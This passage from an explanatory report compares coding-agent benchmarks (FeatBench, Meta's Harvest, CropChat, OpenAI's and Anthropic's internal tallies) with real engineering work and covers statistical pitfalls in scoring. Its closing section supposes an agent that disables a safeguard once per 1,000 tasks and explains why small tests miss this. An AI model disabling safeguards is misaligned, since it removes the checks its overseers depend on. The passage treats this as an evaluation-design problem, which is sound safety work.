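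Shayanfar and colleagues profiled 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, two covering issues and three covering features. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three dimensions. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes from GitHub issues.

The feature benchmarks differ partly because of how they were built. FeatBench includes only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines from a working program and has the agent restore the lost functionality, so nearly all of its gold patches only add code. A team that mostly modifies existing features would learn more from FeatBench.

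The researchers also ran six combinations of model and harness on every task, for 14,922 runs in total. Successful runs tended to involve changes that were less scattered and in less central code than those in failed runs. This held for both the Claude and the Qwen models, but the associations were weak to moderate, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures were also relatively common on tasks that mix additions with deletions, possibly because adapting existing code is hard, but the benchmarks differ in too many ways for the study to establish the reason.

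To use the profile, a team collects past changes of the kind it wants agents to make, along with the original requests and tests. It calculates the seven indicators for these changes and for the tasks in each benchmark it is considering. If a third of its own changes involve modules that much of the program imports, and hardly any of a benchmark's tasks do, the team can add some of those changes to the evaluation. It has to use the same scale for its own changes and the benchmark tasks. If it scaled them separately, the most central change in each collection would get the top score even if one was far more central than the other.

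When a change lacks a written request or tests, Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to record it as a gap, because silently dropping such changes could make the evaluation easier than the real work. They also advise giving the agent the same information that engineers would give it. A benchmark that supplies the names and inputs of the required functions is a fair test if the team's engineers normally decide these before handing over a task.

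The profile requires a finished patch, so it can't describe questions or code reviews, and a team can't calculate it for a new request. It also doesn't measure how vague a request is or how much business knowledge it requires. The session alignment score from JetBrains' researchers fills some of these gaps because it compares kinds of requests rather than kinds of patches. Nobody has tested whether teams that use the profile choose better agents.

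### A benchmark from Meta's own sessions

Meta built a benchmark called Harvest from its developers' conversations with an AI coding assistant. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe the automated process that turns a conversation into a task:

1. It finds a conversation in which the developer sent one message and some of the assistant's code ended up in a merged change.
2. It discards messages that tests can't evaluate, such as requests for an explanation, and messages that point to the finished change.
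3. It undoes the change in the current version of the code, or drops the task if later changes make that impossible.
4. It finds tests that exercise the changed code and keeps those that fail without the change.

SWE-bench restores an old copy of the project, but Meta can't easily do this with its one huge repository, because its search services cover mainly the latest version and some of its programming tools expire after as little as 30 days. Tasks therefore stop working as the code changes, and Meta has to keep replacing them. Replacing them also makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training.

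The process reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, 47.7% of the tasks are in Hack, a programming language developed at Meta, and 18.9% are in Python. Refactoring and new features are the most common kinds of task, and no kind makes up more than a quarter. The messages are the developers' own words and often require knowledge of the company's internal names and tools.

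Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 42.9%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about one point lower than Opus, a gap Jha and colleagues consider too small to rank the three models. With 132 tasks, the margin of error for a single score is about 8 points.

Changes to the harness mattered more than the choice among the top three models. With a basic harness, files explaining Meta's code and conventions raised Opus's solve rate by 6.4 points. With a harness that had three times as many tools, the files didn't help and may have lowered the rate slightly. Meta couldn't have learned this about its own code from a public leaderboard.

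Harvest is still not a representative sample of what Meta's developers ask for. Every task comes from a request that led to a merged change containing the assistant's code, so it leaves out requests where the assistant failed completely. This probably makes the tasks easier than average. But developers may have finished some of the changes by hand, and the tests may then check for things the original message didn't mention. The scores are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often a request will succeed.

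Research-Driven Engineering Leadership advises other companies to build a similar evaluation and suggests that even a few dozen tasks will be more informative than a public leaderboard. That is plausible when the public tasks are very different from the company's. But with 36 tasks and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points. Jarmak recommends comparing two agents task by task, which reduces the uncertainty because both face the same easy and hard tasks.

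### OpenAI's tally of its researchers' tasks

An evaluation can also use the work that agents are already doing, without turning it into a benchmark. In the November 2026 report mentioned earlier, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Tasks | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
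|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run models for users | – | 25% (August–October) |

In an earlier version of the tally, described in OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may have included much of the work that is hardest to check. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a success rate can change a lot depending on whether it counts tasks that needed intervention.

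OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. Suppose the agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, and these were the only two kinds of task. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation, and they often solve it by pricing a fixed basket of goods. OpenAI could apply March's task mix to October's success rates if it had enough tasks of each kind in both months.

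The tally also covers only work that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic publishes a broader index. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index weights each task by how long it would take a person, and "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. The 26% and OpenAI's 46% can't show which company's agents are better, because the first is a share of Anthropic's research and development work and the second is a success rate on delegated tasks.

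### Human time and difficulty for AI

A task that takes a person a long time may be easy for an agent, and a quick one may be hard. Wang and colleagues also object that completion time depends on the person as well as the task, so they measure a task's complexity by its number of distinct steps instead. When they checked this measure, a language model picked the task with more steps as the more complex one in 83% of comparisons. But under this measure, renaming a file and finding an intermittent fault are equally complex if each is one step.

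The human task times are often uncertain. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess these times for its longest tasks. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the estimated time horizons by 28% to 47%.

These problems are more serious when a team uses time to measure difficulty than when it uses time as a weight. A team that wants to know how much labor an agent could replace needs to know how long people take, even if that doesn't predict whether the agent will succeed. The team can measure success separately for each kind of work. But time records are becoming less reliable, as METR found in its second trial, when some developers ran several agents at once.

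### Work that changes or disappears

Some of an engineer's work exists only because people have to coordinate. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, which OpenAI attributes partly to coding agents. An evaluation that copied the job as it was before coding agents would include many conversations that agents have made unnecessary.

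Other coordination will probably remain. An agent can find out why an experiment crashed without asking anyone, but it can't settle a disagreement between sales and security. An evaluation can allow for this difference by checking results rather than activities. If the agent learns the right file format from an old document, it shouldn't lose points for not asking a colleague.

Work that remains can still become a larger or smaller share of the total, as debugging did in Anthropic's sessions. Replacing tasks regularly, as Meta does, keeps a benchmark current but makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If one model scores 60% on the spring tasks and a newer one scores 65% on the autumn tasks, the autumn tasks might be easier or harder. Running the older model on the autumn tasks would show which. If it scores 50%, the newer model's lead is 15 points rather than 5.

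### Private tasks

Meta's tasks contain private code, so outsiders can't check them for the faults that audits found in public benchmarks. Jha and colleagues published their instructions for the classifiers and human checkers, so other companies can copy the method but can't verify the scores. Private tasks are acceptable when a company is choosing an agent for itself, because it can inspect them. They are a bigger problem when a company uses the results to persuade others, as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. An outside evaluator can help, but readers may still have to take much on trust. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for a November 2026 assessment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI.

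An evaluation can also use real sessions that are public. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) presents CropChat, an open benchmark of 242 tasks from 61 public repositories. The best combination of model and harness solved 39.3% of them. In a private version of the benchmark, the original developers approved over 94% of the task descriptions and other items they checked.

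CropChat is less realistic in some ways so that its tasks are clearer. It combines everything a developer asked for over a stretch of work into one description, so the agent starts with requirements that the developer may have mentioned only later. Future models may also train on its public tasks, so a company could use a benchmark like this to check its own evaluation method and keep its own tasks for the final decision.

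### Tests for dangerous abilities

Some evaluations shouldn't resemble ordinary work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. That decision depended on whether the model could carry out a serious attack, however rarely engineers ask for one. A representative sample of their requests would contain almost no relevant tasks. Such a test should use difficult attacks and give the model good tools, because a weak setup could miss an ability that an attacker would later find.

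Realistic tasks do help test whether an agent does harmful things during normal work, but the evaluation has to be large. If an agent disables a safeguard in one of every 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. At a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day, it would happen about ten times a day.
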